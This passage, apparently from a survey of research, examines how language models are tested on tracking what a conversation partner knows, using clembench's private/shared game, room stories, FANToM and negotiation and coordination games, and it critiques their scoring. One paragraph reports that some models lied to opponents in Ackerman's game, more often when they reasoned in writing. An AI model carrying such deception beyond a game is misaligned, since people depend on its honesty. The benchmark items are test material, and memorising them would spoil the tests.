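Leaving the answers in the game's history is risky because models build on the text they are given. Moore, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Ask WhAI*, had language models play medical specialists who examined the same simulated child and wrote in a shared record. Early notes strongly influenced later reasoning, even when new evidence contradicted them, and hiding those notes weakened the effect. In the travel game, a customer whose history includes the sentence "The agent doesn't know my second date" might well mention that date next. Moore and colleagues kept their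 questions about the specialists' beliefs outside the record.

Some designers deliberately carry answers over from one game to the next. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), agents repeatedly play Avalon, a game of hidden roles. After each game, they write down observations about every other player and keep them for later games. This is useful for studying reputation, but it means that a post-game question is harmless only if no other game follows.

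Each question should also be sent in its own request. If the evaluator asks about all ten details in one exchange, a customer who has said yes seven times may keep saying yes, and a mistake about one detail may affect the next answer. With separate requests, the order of the questions makes no difference.

Separate requests also let the evaluator decide later what to ask. Since no answer had entered the discussion, Huang and colleagues could reconstruct the exact text behind any earlier question from their saved logs. All 8,840 reconstructions they tested matched the original. They then asked 24,480 new questions about several points in the discussions without rerunning any discussions. *Beyond Survival* (2025) also uses recorded games. Its question writers must specify the last message the model may read, and the text up to that point must be enough to answer the question without giving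 the answer away. For the travel chat, an evaluator could cut a frozen transcript after the fifth message and ask whether the agent knows the class yet. This recreates the player's situation only if the log also includes the player's private instructions and any notes it kept.

With a frozen transcript, the evaluator can also question an outside reader who has the chat but not the customer's instructions. This reader doesn't know the highest price, so they can't project that knowledge onto the agent. If the reader answers correctly and the customer doesn't, the chat contained enough evidence and the customer failed to use it.

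In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison after negotiations between models. A model identified the partner's top priority 51.2% of the time when questioned as the negotiator and 53.8% of the time when questioned as an uninvolved reader, a difference small enough to be chance. Li and colleagues infer that having negotiated a deal gives no advantage over reading about it. However, one model answered all the questions although two families of models had played, so some answers "from the negotiator" came from a model that hadn't negotiated. The comparison therefore shows only that being addressed as the negotiator made little difference.

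### Yes or no, a list, or everything

The table shows four ways of asking about the midpoint of the travel chat, when the agent knows the departure city, destination, date and means of transport.

| Question | Asked of | Correct answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent know which class you want? | Customer | No | A coin toss is right half the time |
| Which of these ten details does the agent know? | Customer | The four details | One slip can spoil the whole answer |
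| List everything the agent knows about your trip | Customer | The four details | An omission may only be an oversight |
| Which details does the customer think you know? | Agent | The four details | The agent can simply list what it knows |

Answers to yes-or-no questions are the easiest to check against the record. The question should name the type of fact and not its value, since asking the agent whether the customer's limit is €600 would reveal the limit. Bara and colleagues also allowed "maybe" in MindCraft. That answer would be reasonable after a hint such as "We're on a tight budget", but the evaluator has to decide in advance how to score it.

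Picking from a list makes lucky guesses much rarer, because ten details can form 1,024 sets. But if only the exact set counts, a customer who is right about each detail 95% of the time, with independent errors, will be fully correct only about 60% of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60). Scoring each detail separately avoids this problem and shows which details the customer got wrong.

The choice of facts on the list also matters. *Towards Collaborative Plan Acquisition through Theory of Mind Modeling in Situated Dialogue* (Bara, Ma and colleagues, 2023), a later study with MindCraft, distinguishes two tasks. In one, a neural network predicts whether the partner knows a single recipe step, which the player may not know either. In the other, it predicts, for every step the player knows, whether the partner knows it too. The second task is more useful during play because it identifies what the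 player should tell the partner next. In the travel game, it would show the customer that the agent has not yet heard about the second date.

Asking the player to list everything its partner knows comes closest to what a player has to do in a real conversation, where nobody supplies a list of facts to consider. But a customer who leaves out the means of transport may think the agent doesn't know it, or may not have thought of it, so the evaluator can follow up with a yes-or-no question in a separate request. A person or another model also has to match the wording of open answers to the record.

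*SpatialToM* (2026) sets up a second-order question that a player can't answer correctly from its own knowledge. Agent A privately looks into three of six cabinets, then watches agent B check two, and none of them holds the target. A has now ruled out four or five cabinets, depending on whether the two sets overlap. A is then asked which cabinets B believes A has ruled out. B doesn't know about A's private search, so only the cabinets that B checked while A was in view count. The correct answer therefore contains at most two cabinets and possibly none, while an agent that answers from its own knowledge will list four or five.

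In conversation, the evaluator also has to choose a standard for scoring second-order answers, such as the agent's answer when asked what the customer thinks the agent knows. The evaluator can compare that answer with the disclosure record or with what the customer says when questioned separately. If the customer has forgotten mentioning the date, the two standards differ, and an agent that has noticed the customer's mistake is marked correct only under the second. In their negotiation study, Li and colleagues scored each second-order answer against both the true state of affairs and the partner's reported belief.

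### How much does the wording matter?

Huang and colleagues used frozen transcripts of their group discussions to test how the wording of a question affects the answer. They had originally told the agents to answer from their own knowledge and the group's discussion, so an agent that gave the false answer might have believed it or might just have been reporting the discussion. They were asking what an agent believed about a fact, but the same difficulty arises when asking what a partner knows.

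They tried three alternatives. In the first, they asked the agent which answer it believed itself and told it that it was free to disagree with the discussion. The second used the same words but replaced the label "You" on the agent's own messages with an ordinary agent number, so the agent couldn't tell which messages it had written. This tested whether agents were only trying to be consistent with what they had said in public. In the third, they asked which answer the group had mainly settled on. The table gives the results for the final round with three adversaries, averaged over six models and three sets of questions.

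| Wording | Agents giving the false answer | Originally false answers that stayed false |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.8% | – |
| Your own answer | 53.1% | 86.4% |
| Your own answer, messages anonymised | 53.9% | 86.4% |
| The group's conclusion | 61.5% | 89.6% |

Most false answers persisted under every wording, which suggests that the agents were not merely summarising the discussion or sticking to their earlier statements. But of the agents that said the group had settled on the false answer, 13.7% gave the true one when asked for their own. The effect of wording also differed widely between models. Asking for the agent's own answer lowered the rate of false answers from 69.8% to 54.8% for Gemma 4, but left it almost unchanged for Mistral Small 3.2 (66.4% to 66.9%). A ranking of models could therefore depend on which wording the evaluator chose.

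The format of a question can also change the answer. In Moore and colleagues' medical simulation, a model playing a pediatrician was asked whether an infection had triggered the child's symptoms. When it chose between "skeptical", "neutral" and "believes", it was no more than neutral after the third consultation. When it had to list ten possible diagnoses first, it had already named a closely related syndrome by then. Moore and colleagues attribute the change to the word "diagnoses", which seems to have overridden the cautious role they gave the model. This was a single invented case, so it shows only that such an effect can occur.

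In the travel game, "Have you told the agent your highest price?" and "Does the agent know your highest price?" have different correct answers if the customer never stated the price but the agent worked it out from last year's limit. The first question should be scored against a strict disclosure record and the second against a lenient one. An evaluator who mixes them up will mark correct answers as wrong.

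## What did the first direct test find?

The first test to put such questions to chatbots was private/shared, one of the original games in clembench. It grew out of the 2022 study of scorekeeping in dialogues about pictures. The networks in that study had no way to answer questions about who knew what, so the study used a classifier to infer this from their internal states.

### The 2022 forerunner

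Madureira and Schlangen used rules to convert many of the questions and answers in these dialogues into pairs of opposite statements, such as "it is sunny" and "it is not sunny". The classifier had to label each statement as private or shared after every turn.

At turn 5 of 10, when the two labels are fairly balanced, the classifier was right 77–79% of the time. It was still right 60–69% of the time when Madureira and Schlangen trained it without any information about the dialogue. Some facts usually come up early in such dialogues and others late, so the statement alone helps predict the label. The internal states therefore added only about 9 to 19 percentage points. On a sample of 94 statements, three human annotators averaged 97.5%, compared with 73–80% for the networks.

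### How private/shared works

In private/shared, the language model has a list of items and answers a questioner, a simple program that fills in a form by asking for one item at a time, in random order. Chalamalasetti and colleagues wrote five versions and ran ten games of each.

| Version | Items on the form | Probes per game |
|---|---|---|
| Travel agency (the model is the customer) | 5 | 30 |
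| Job interview (the model is the applicant) | 5 | 30 |
| Restaurant (the model is the guest) | 5 | 30 |
| Numbers assigned to letters | 10 | 110 |
| Things at places | 15 | 240 |

The first three are the kind of everyday conversation that probably appears often in training data. The other two are deliberately abstract. For example, the model might have to report that the letter D stands for 7666, or that the piano is on the left.

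In the travel version, the instructions list the customer's details, state that the travel agent does not know them yet, and call for short, direct answers. The model must begin its messages to the agent with "ANSWER" and its replies to probes with "ASIDE". The program probes the model about every item before the conversation starts and again after each answer, so a form with n items takes n + 1 rounds of n probes.

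All probes are yes-or-no questions, but some are about what the agent knows and others are about what the customer has said. For example, one probe is "Is the travel agent aware of the dates of your trip?" and another is about whether the customer has informed the agent about the class. In other games, the two kinds of question can have different correct answers, but not here, because the agent can learn an item only from the customer.

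The program sends each probe as a separate request that doesn't become part of the game. If it can't find a valid answer in the reply, it sends the probe again with extra instructions. After five failed attempts, it abandons the game at the end of that round. In the main conversation, however, a single answer with the wrong label ends the game immediately.

### The score

A game's score combines two measures. Slot-filling accuracy, s, is the share of the model's answers to the questioner that contain the right value. Kappa, κ, measures how well the replies to the probes agree with the truth, corrected for chance. The quality score is their harmonic mean, with any negative κ counted as zero:

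quality = 100 × 2sκ / (s + κ)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model that fills in the form perfectly but guesses at the probes scores about zero.

If the model discloses exactly one item per answer, the correct reply is "yes" to none of the probes in the first round, all of them in the last, and half of them over the whole game. κ then equals 2a − 1, where a is the share of probes the model gets right. If the model also fills in the whole form correctly, its score simplifies to 100 × (2 − 1/a), which is 67 points when it gets 75% of the probes right and 89 when it gets 90% right.

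### Results in 2023

Chalamalasetti and colleagues tested nine models. Five of them (Luminous, Falcon, Vicuna, Open-Assistant and Koala) completed no games. The table shows the other four. The last column is the product of the two before it, so unfinished games count as zero.

| Model | Games completed | Quality of completed games | Quality with unfinished games as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 90.79 | 90.8 |
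| Claude 1.3 | 100% | 84.87 | 84.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64% | 72.83 | 46.6 |
| GPT-3 | 16% | 14.1 | 2.3 |

Even the best players were rarely perfect. GPT-4 got every item and every probe right in only two of the 49 games in its detailed results, and Claude did so in one of 50. This is partly because the longer games give so many chances to make a mistake. In the letters version, GPT-4 averaged only 1.4 mistakes in 110 probes, but it made at least one in every game.

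Job interviews were the hardest version. Claude got about 68% of the probes right, and did much worse on items it had disclosed early in the interview than on later ones. Chalamalasetti and colleagues suggest that interview questions may lead the model to answer as a real applicant would, at more length than the game calls for.

### Shared facts that the models called private

The most common mistake by GPT-4 and Claude was to treat a shared fact as still private. In one game, GPT-4 told the questioner that the number for D was 4333. When the program then asked whether the questioner knew the number for D, GPT-4 said no.

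Projection would produce the opposite mistake. GPT-3.5 did more often describe private facts as shared in the travel, restaurant and places versions, although a general tendency to say yes would produce the same pattern. The instructions may have pushed GPT-4 and Claude the other way, because the sentence saying that the agent does not know the details yet stays at the top of the conversation for the whole game, even after it stops being true.

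The wording of the probes may also have caused some of the recorded errors. In one travel game, Claude had disclosed all five details by the end but denied that the agent knew the transport, the class or the date. The program marked all three replies as wrong, but only the one about the class was clearly wrong. The customer was travelling by overnight bus, and the probe asked whether the agent knew if it was "by plane or by train". The date was "anytime next week", and the probe asked about "the dates of your trip". Across all the travel games, both Claude and GPT-4 did worst on transport and date, getting 80–88% of those probes right, compared with 92–97% for the other three details.

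### Wrong labels and early answers

Most of the unfinished games ended because a model used the wrong label, in some cases with an otherwise plausible answer. In the game, a model has to talk to two parties through an interface built for one. A generic reminder to answer carefully was sometimes enough to get the right label. GPT-3.5 had a different problem in the letters version, where it completed only one game in ten. For some letters, instead of answering yes or no, it replied that it had no information about what the questioner knew.

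Recording disclosures was difficult when models gave information too early. A customer who is asked only for the departure city may also name the destination, so the program searches each answer for the values of other items too. This works when a customer volunteers a detail, but works badly when a model invents the agent's next questions and answers those as well. In the two travel games that GPT-3 completed, it disclosed only 30% of the items at the moment the questioner asked for them.

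The program also checked values by exact text matching, so it rejected "playing the piano" when the list said "playing piano". That lowered slot-filling accuracy but did not affect the probes. If an applicant invents a skill, the program still marks the model correct for saying that the recruiter has been told about the applicant's skills, because the recruiter has heard a value, even though it is wrong.

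### How leaving out unfinished games flatters a model

GPT-3.5's score of 72.83 is an average over the 32 games it completed. Leaving out the other 18 means assuming they would have gone about as well. Counting them as zero is too harsh, because a wrong label doesn't show whether the model knew what its partner knew.

If GPT-3.5 had scored zero in all 18 unfinished games, its average would be 46.6, and if it had played them all perfectly, its average would be 82.6. Even the higher figure is below Claude's 84.9, so GPT-3.5 would rank behind Claude either way. The same calculation for GPT-3 gives a range of 2.3 to 86.3, so its eight completed games are very weak evidence of how well it can keep score.

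Averages for a single version can be even more misleading. GPT-3.5's best result, 90 points in the letters version, is based on one game. An extreme case is taboo, another clembench game, in which one player describes a word without using certain related words. Vicuna would rank first on quality alone because it earned a perfect 100 on the games it completed, but it completed only three of 59. GPT-4 completed 95% of its games and earned 76.

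The benchmark's overall score, the clemscore, is meant to prevent this. It multiplies a model's average quality across all games by its average completion rate. Because it averages before multiplying, it can still be too generous. Suppose a model completes every round of one game with a quality of 20, and 20% of the rounds of another with a quality of 100. Counting unfinished rounds as zero gives 20 points for each game and 20 overall. The clemscore multiplies the average quality of 60 by the average completion rate of 60%, which gives 36.

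### Later versions of the game

The clembench team kept private/shared in *clembench2024* (Beyer, Chalamalasetti and colleagues, 2024), but created new instances of every game and corrected some of the rules for reading and scoring answers. They warn that their scores are not directly comparable with those from 2023. Team members also played four of the games, with an average quality score of 86.93, but private/shared was not among them. Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues (2025) rely on the same human results in *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation*, so neither paper shows how well people do at private/shared.

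In *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025) tested eight models with publicly available weights on two large question-answering benchmarks and a set of clembench games, including private/shared. Going from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 improved performance much more in private/shared than on the benchmarks. Size doesn't fully explain performance in the game, because Llama 3.3 and the similarly large Qwen2.5 72B performed very differently in it despite doing about equally well on the benchmarks.

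The project's home page, clembench's *Systematic Evaluation of Chat-Optimized Language Models as Conversational Agents*, does not list private/shared among the current games, but the team was still using it in August 2026. Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, ran it in 30 languages, with 25 games per language for each of nine models. These are the English results:

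| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 90 |
| GLM-5.2 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 72 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 48 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 41 |
| Apertus-1.5-8B | 27 |

Each score is the completion rate multiplied by the quality, so the closest comparison with 2023 is the last column of the earlier table. If the rules are still broadly the same, 97 points means a model gets about 97% of the probes right, or makes roughly one mistake in a game with five items. The game can therefore barely distinguish the best models in English, although it still separates the weaker ones. Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, scored far below the much smaller Qwen3.6.

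Multiplying the two figures corrects the inflated score but obscures why a model scored low. Gemma's 48 could mean that it completed half its games almost perfectly, or that it completed them all but often lost track of what the questioner knew.

The results in other languages raise the same doubt. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 74–77 in Lithuanian and Latvian, but 90–94 in Irish and Maltese, which have the least web text of the 30 languages. Claude scored 66 in Finnish, where GPT-5.4 scored 94, and Qwen3.6 scored 0 in Arabic. Models are unlikely to lose track of a partner's knowledge this unevenly. The cause may be errors in the translated prompts, since native speakers checked only six languages, or problems with how the program reads answers. Hakimov and colleagues attribute some near-zero completion rates in their benchmark to problems with reading the answers rather than to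 a lack of ability. They also ran each language only once, so chance may play a part.

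## Do recent models know what a partner knows?

The English version of the private/shared task has become too easy to show where the best models go wrong. Three studies from 2026 use harder tasks. In the first, players leave a room and miss what happens there. In the second, a model must infer a negotiator's priorities, which the negotiator may never have revealed. In the third, two players must choose the same word without exchanging messages.

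### Who was in the room?

Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, built a text game for two teams of two. The model plays A, its teammate is B, and their opponents are C and D. The model reads a short story about who puts which object into a bag, a box or a basket, who moves it, and who enters or leaves the room. Players in the room notice everything that happens there, while players outside learn only who comes and goes. After the story, the program announces which player will have to name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that player's team one point.

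Before the answer, the model may take one action. It can ask or tell another player what a container holds, and loses half a point for doing either, or it can pass without losing any.

Suppose B puts an apple in the bag and leaves. D then moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag. If B has to say what is in the bag, B will say "an apple", so the model should give up half a point to tell B about the ball. If B had stayed in the room, the same message would waste half a point. The model's action therefore shows what it assumes B knows, even though nobody has asked it what B knows.

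The game contains four tasks:

| Task | What the model must tell apart | Correct actions |
|---|---|---|
| Teammate knowledge | B saw the last change, or missed it | Pass, or tell B |
| True or false belief | B has left, and B's belief is still right, or has become wrong | Pass, or tell B |
| Self-knowledge | The model saw the final state, or left while others stayed | Pass, or ask B |
| Teammate or opponent | The other player is on its side, or is not | Ask or tell B, or give an opponent no help |

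The 26 scenarios differ in who knows what. Each model played every scenario ten times, with different objects and containers. A model that always chose the same one of the two plausible actions would score 50% on a task.

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. Ten people, whom Ackerman recruited through online groups about AI alignment, also played each scenario once and did well at all four tasks. Ackerman uses their results only to confirm that the scenarios are clear, because the group is too small and unusual to represent people in general. A search of about 4.6 trillion tokens of public training text found few or no copies of most of the game's distinctive phrases, so the models had probably not memorised it.

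### The teammate's knowledge and the model's own

Ackerman tested models with and without letting them write out their reasoning before acting. Without written reasoning, no model did notably better than chance at the self-knowledge task, but the newest ones matched the human players on tasks about others. Ackerman writes that models older than GPT-5 failed at every task, but the detailed results show that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, chose the right action in 90% of the teammate-knowledge games.

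A model can fail at this game because it doesn't track who knows what, or because it can't use that information to choose the right move. To separate these causes, Ackerman tested seven of the more capable models on two more versions of the game, again without written reasoning. In the first, the model read the story but answered a yes-or-no question, such as "Does B know for certain what the bag currently contains?", instead of choosing an action. In the second, it still chose an action, but a list of what each player knew or believed replaced the story.

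| Whose knowledge | Correct answers to the question | Correct actions after the story | Correct actions after the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teammate's | 95.0% | 89.3% | 98.1% |
| The model's own | 61.5% | 53.2% | 91.9% |

The answers come from only six models because Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not keep its responses to one word. Excluding it from the story's action scores would change those scores by less than a point.

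These models can clearly tell what a teammate knows, and they hardly ever project their own knowledge onto the teammate. When B had missed a change, Ackerman also asked what B believed the container held. The model had seen the change, so projection would have led it to name the actual contents. In 99.7% of cases, the six models named the object B had last seen. GPT-4o mini, one of a separate group of seven weak models, did so only 16% of the time, and all of its errors named the actual contents.

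The models averaged 61.5% on their own knowledge, but scores varied widely. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 were right 52.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 exactly 50%, while Gemini 3 Flash reached 77.5%. With so few models, the 95% interval for the average runs from 49% to 74%, which includes chance. General ability doesn't seem to help much, since the seven weak models averaged 73.8% on the same question. In the game itself, five of the seven capable models scored exactly 50%, which is what a model gets by passing every time.

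In the travel game, a customer who behaved like these models would correctly answer questions about what the agent has heard, but might wrongly claim to know whether a discount is available.

### Is the gap really about self and other?

The two tasks differ in whose knowledge they concern and in what evidence the story provides. The story describes the changes that B misses, which gives the model evidence of B's ignorance, but it has to leave out any changes that the model itself misses. In one scenario, C puts an apple in the box, the model leaves, and the story ends. To realise that its knowledge of the box may be out of date, the model has to think of events that the story doesn't mention.

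A fairer comparison would have both A and B leave while C stays. The evaluator could then ask the model about B's knowledge and about its own, and the story would not describe what either had missed. If the model still did better on B, the difference would have to come from how it treats itself.

The payoffs also make the action scores harder to interpret. Suppose a model assigns probability p to the apple still being in the box. If it passes, its team can expect p points. If it asks B, and B answers truthfully, the team earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points. Passing is therefore better whenever p is above 0.5, and nothing in the story suggests that anyone has touched the box. A model that passes may recognize that it isn't certain and be taking a reasonable gamble. Ackerman chose the point values arbitrarily. The yes-or-no question avoids this problem because it asks about certainty and answering it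 loses no points, so the 61.5% is better evidence of a weakness than the 53.2%.

With the list in place of the story, six of the seven capable models chose correctly every time in the self-knowledge task. Ackerman concludes that these models can choose the right action once they are told who knows what, but have difficulty working this out from the story. However, the list also gives a model that has left the room the reminder "Things can happen while you are out of the room." With the story, the model has to think of this itself. The reminder may also raise the model's estimate of the risk of passing.

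The list did not help every model. DeepSeek V3.1, the seventh capable model, fell from 60% to 43% in the self-knowledge task. The seven weak models rose only from 44% to 52% on average in the teammate-knowledge task, so knowing who knows what would not have been enough for them. Among them, Kimi K2 rose from 55% to 85%, while Qwen3-Next-80B fell from 38% to 3%, apparently because it misread the list.

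### What written reasoning changes

When models could reason in writing before acting, even older ones did well on the tasks about others. The best models were nearly perfect on all the tasks, and several recent ones matched the human players on self-knowledge.

In the scenario with the apple in the box, GPT-5 chose to pass when it had to act immediately. When it could reason first, it noted that the three other players had stayed in the room and might have moved things, and it asked B. The written reasoning often restates who saw what, which in effect gives the model the list that Ackerman supplied in the other version.

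Reasoning also helped models avoid telling a teammate what the teammate already knew. In another scenario, B watches an orange go into the bag and then leaves, and nobody touches the bag afterwards. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 gave up half a point to tell B about the orange. With reasoning, it wrote that B already knew, and it passed. This habit of sharing known information explains why six of the seven capable models scored only 53–63% on true and false belief without reasoning, although they were almost perfect at stating what a mistaken teammate believed. The seventh, GPT-5.2, scored 98%.

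A model could get these answers right by reacting to simple patterns, such as a teammate leaving shortly before the end. Ackerman checked this by lengthening the stories, either with events that changed nobody's knowledge or with extra changes in what a player knew. For example, one move might make an absent teammate's belief false and a later move make it true again. Without written reasoning, irrelevant events had small and inconsistent effects, but additional changes of knowledge lowered the scores on tasks about others, as one would expect if the models were following each player's knowledge through the story. Models that reasoned in writing also did worse when irrelevant events were added, seemingly because there was more in the story to confuse them.

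The self-knowledge task was again different, in that longer stories did not make it harder for models with written reasoning. Ackerman takes this as tentative evidence that these models do not solve it by tracking their own state as the story unfolds. Models that called themselves "you" in their reasoning, as the story does, tended to do worse than models that wrote "I", although models that used "I" heavily often also insisted repeatedly that they knew the answer. The link between wording and performance is only a correlation, and DeepSeek-R1 used "I" throughout its reasoning in one of its failures.

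The game also measures deception by checking whether the model lies when its opponent knows the truth and stays silent when its opponent is already mistaken. The capable models did both correctly in only 15% of cases without reasoning, and in 29% when they had the list. Models with written reasoning did much better and lied more often. But the newest versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors, possibly because of how the companies train the models' character. A model can therefore score badly because it declines to lie, even if it knows exactly what its opponent knows.

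Reasoning does not help in every game. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, which uses a board game of coded word clues, found that leading reasoning models did significantly worse than older models on its three theory-of-mind tasks. The steady progress in Ackerman's game may not carry over to games where players communicate.

Nobody communicates in Ackerman's stories. Players learn things by being present, and the model reads about everything it witnesses in short, plain sentences, so it never has to decide whether a hint or paraphrase has disclosed a fact. It also never sees how B reacts to what it says. In the travel chat, by contrast, a large part of the task is working out what the messages have conveyed.

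### Latecomers to a conversation

FANToM, a benchmark Kim and colleagues published in 2023, does use conversation. Several people chat, some leave or arrive late, and the model has to say who knows what was said while some were absent. The model has read the whole conversation but takes no part in it and has no private facts of its own.

*Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 174 of the benchmark's 870 sets of questions. Under the strictest score, a set counts only if the model answers every theory-of-mind question in it correctly. GPT-4, the best model in 2023, had scored 12.3, and graduate students had scored 87.5. All four newer models scored above 60, and GPT-5.5 reached 67.4.

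The models did best when they had to choose between two statements about what someone believed. They did worse when they had to list everyone who knew a fact, sometimes including people who didn't know it and sometimes leaving out people who did. In one conversation, Josue describes volunteering in a remote village in Ecuador, and Nathaniel joins afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 included Nathaniel among those who knew the story because Josue had told it to "the group". In another, GPT-5.5 left out a participant named Cash, who was present when the information came up but said nothing to show he had taken it in.

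GPT-5.5's mistake resembles the one that GPT-4 and Claude made most often in private/shared, where they called shared facts private. It is also less clearly a mistake, because under the rule that a message counts as understood only when the listener gives some evidence of understanding it, Cash's silence would leave open whether Cash understood. The benchmark assumes that anyone present knows what was said, so a model that applies a stricter standard loses points.

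Some of the benchmark's answers are doubtful for other reasons. In one scenario, Elena hears Collin describe a family tradition and leaves. Nina then arrives, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the benchmark, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know the tradition. A model answered that Collin believes Nina does know it, since he seems to have mistaken her for Elena, and this answer is at least as plausible as the benchmark's.

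The comparison with people is also rough, because the students' score comes from the original study, while the post used a smaller sample and had GPT-5.4 nano grade the models' answers. Models released since mid-2026 may well have narrowed the gap further.

### Changing only the reader's own preferences

Unlike the onlooker in FANToM, a negotiator has preferences that could influence its answers. In *Mind or Message?*, Li and colleagues measured how much they do.

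Li and colleagues had two families of models play 160 negotiations over either a job offer or a supply contract. Each negotiation covers five issues with five possible outcomes each, and each side has a private table that divides 100 points among the issues. The two sides always have different top priorities. In half of the negotiations, the players were allowed to misrepresent what they wanted. Li and colleagues then questioned a model about the fixed transcripts from each side's position in nine ways, for a total of 2,880 probes (160 × 2 × 9).

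In the test of projection, an outside reader had to name a negotiator's top priority. The reader had its own stake in similar deals, and so its own table of points. This table matched the negotiator's in one version and had the opposite priorities in the other. Both versions gave the reader identical text about the negotiator.

The reader correctly named the negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time when its own table matched the negotiator's, and 51.6% of the time when its table was the opposite. If it had relied only on the transcript, its own table should have made no difference. It scored higher with the matching table because its own top priority was then the right answer, not because it understood the negotiator better.

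Li and colleagues used an outside reader because changing a negotiator's table would have made that player's earlier offers inconsistent with its preferences. A careful model might then have changed its answer because of the contradiction.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much projection this involves. Suppose the reader names its own top priority with probability q, and otherwise relies on the transcript, which leads it to the right answer with probability a. Its accuracy is then

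- q + (1 − q)a with the matching table, and
- (1 − q)a with the opposite table.

The difference between the two is q, so q = 0.666 − 0.516 = 0.15, and a = 0.516 / 0.85 ≈ 0.61. On this account, the reader projects in about one answer in seven. With the opposite table, it is wrong 48% of the time, and projection accounts for 15 of those 48 points. Most of the errors would remain without projection, although Li and colleagues call it "the specific failure mode".

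Some of the remaining errors may have been unavoidable, because the correct answers come from the players' private tables, which no rule required them to disclose. If a negotiator hid a top priority well, even a perfect reader would have to guess. The test is about what a partner wants, not what the partner knows. A customer in the travel game could be very bad at guessing which details matter most to the agent and still know exactly which ones the agent has heard.

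Other changes to the probes had smaller effects. Rewriting the negotiator's messages in an assertive tone instead of an accommodating one, with the same offers, raised accuracy from 47.2% to 52.5%. Describing the negotiator as senior or junior did not change accuracy. The reader is therefore not equally sensitive to every change in the prompt, but a table of points suggests a rival answer, while tone and seniority do not. The reader may have picked up priorities from the nearest table without treating them as its own. An evaluator could check this by adding a version in which the table belongs to a stranger. If the answers shifted just as much, the effect would not be projection.

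Simple projection doesn't explain the results for one of the five issues, on which both sides wanted the same outcome. A model that assumed the other negotiator shared its wishes would have recognised the agreement. When questioned as negotiators, models recognised it only 36.9% of the time, and 76.6% of the deals missed the outcome that was best for both sides. People make the same mistake when they assume that the other side's interests oppose theirs. The models seem to have projected which issues mattered most, but not which outcome they preferred.

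### Predicting the partner's belief

*Mind or Message?* compares first-order and second-order questions about two negotiators, here called Ana and Ben. In the first-order question, the model answering for Ben names Ana's top priority, and it is right 51.2% of the time. In the second-order question, the model answering for Ana says what Ben believes her top priority is, and its answer matches Ben's 72.5% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents "track the conversation far better than they track the mind behind it".

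However, the same model answered for both Ana and Ben, regardless of which models had negotiated. When it predicted Ben's belief, it was predicting what it would itself say after reading the same transcript. If it tends to treat the first issue someone raises as their top priority, it will do so when answering for either player, and the two answers will match even if it doesn't represent what Ben believes.

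The published figures show that the answers given for Ana and Ben matched more often than independent answers would. The model answering for Ana named her true top priority 68.8% of the time, and the model answering for Ben named it 51.2% of the time. If the answers were independent, both would be right in 0.688 × 0.512 ≈ 35% of cases and both would be wrong in 0.312 × 0.488 ≈ 15%. Even if they chose the same wrong issue every time both were wrong, they would match in only about 50% of cases, but they matched in 72.5%.

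This common source could be the transcript, if Ana's messages point so clearly to one issue that any reader would choose it, or the tendencies of the one model that did all the reading. Using different models for Ana and Ben would help to tell which. The transcript would be the more likely explanation if the answers still matched about 72% of the time, and the model's tendencies would be if the figure fell towards 50%. Li and colleagues name a second reader as the obvious next step.

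Another reason for caution is that Ana's answers matched her own true priority almost as often as they matched Ben's stated belief, and the difference of 3.8 points could easily be chance. The model may have been partly projecting Ana's knowledge again, this time by assuming that Ben knew what she wanted.

### Choosing the same word

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) uses a game with no conversation. Two players see the same four words and win if they choose the same one without communicating. Economists use the term Schelling point for a choice that each player can expect the other to find obvious. Each player has a profession, and which word is obvious depends on whether each knows the other's.

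In one scenario, a tailor and a surgeon choose from "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". If each knows the other's profession, "stitches" is the natural choice because it suits both. If only the tailor knows the other's profession, the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring and will probably choose "scalpel", so the tailor should choose it too. If neither knows, Rocca and colleagues expect both to choose "bicycle", which is unrelated to either profession.

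Each of 14 models played against a copy of itself in ten scenarios, each with three versions of who knows what. The models played every version three times: once with no request for reasoning, once when asked to think step by step, and once when asked to think about what each player knows. That makes 90 games per model and 1,260 in all. The table shows how often both players chose the expected word.

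| Who knows the other's profession | Expected word | Most models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players | stitches | Under 50% | Nearly 100% |
| Only the tailor | scalpel | About 20–30% | Nearly 100% |
| Neither player | bicycle | 10–30% when told to think about what each player knows, almost never otherwise | Struggled unless told to think about this |

Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word in 1 of 16 games, or about 6%, and would agree on some word in a quarter of them. Most models therefore did better than chance when only the tailor knew, but still failed in the large majority of games.

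The models failed even though their instructions included what the other player knew. For example, one model playing the tailor wrote that the surgeon knew its profession, and chose "fabric", although its instructions said the surgeon did not know who the tailor was. When only one player knew the other's profession, the most common errors in the failed games were misstating or ignoring what the partner knew. The models usually described their own knowledge correctly. When neither player knew the other's profession, the most common error was choosing the word for one's own profession. A model playing the carpenter chose "sawdust", expecting that a complete stranger might follow "the same logic". This projection often occurred together with false statements about what the partner knew.

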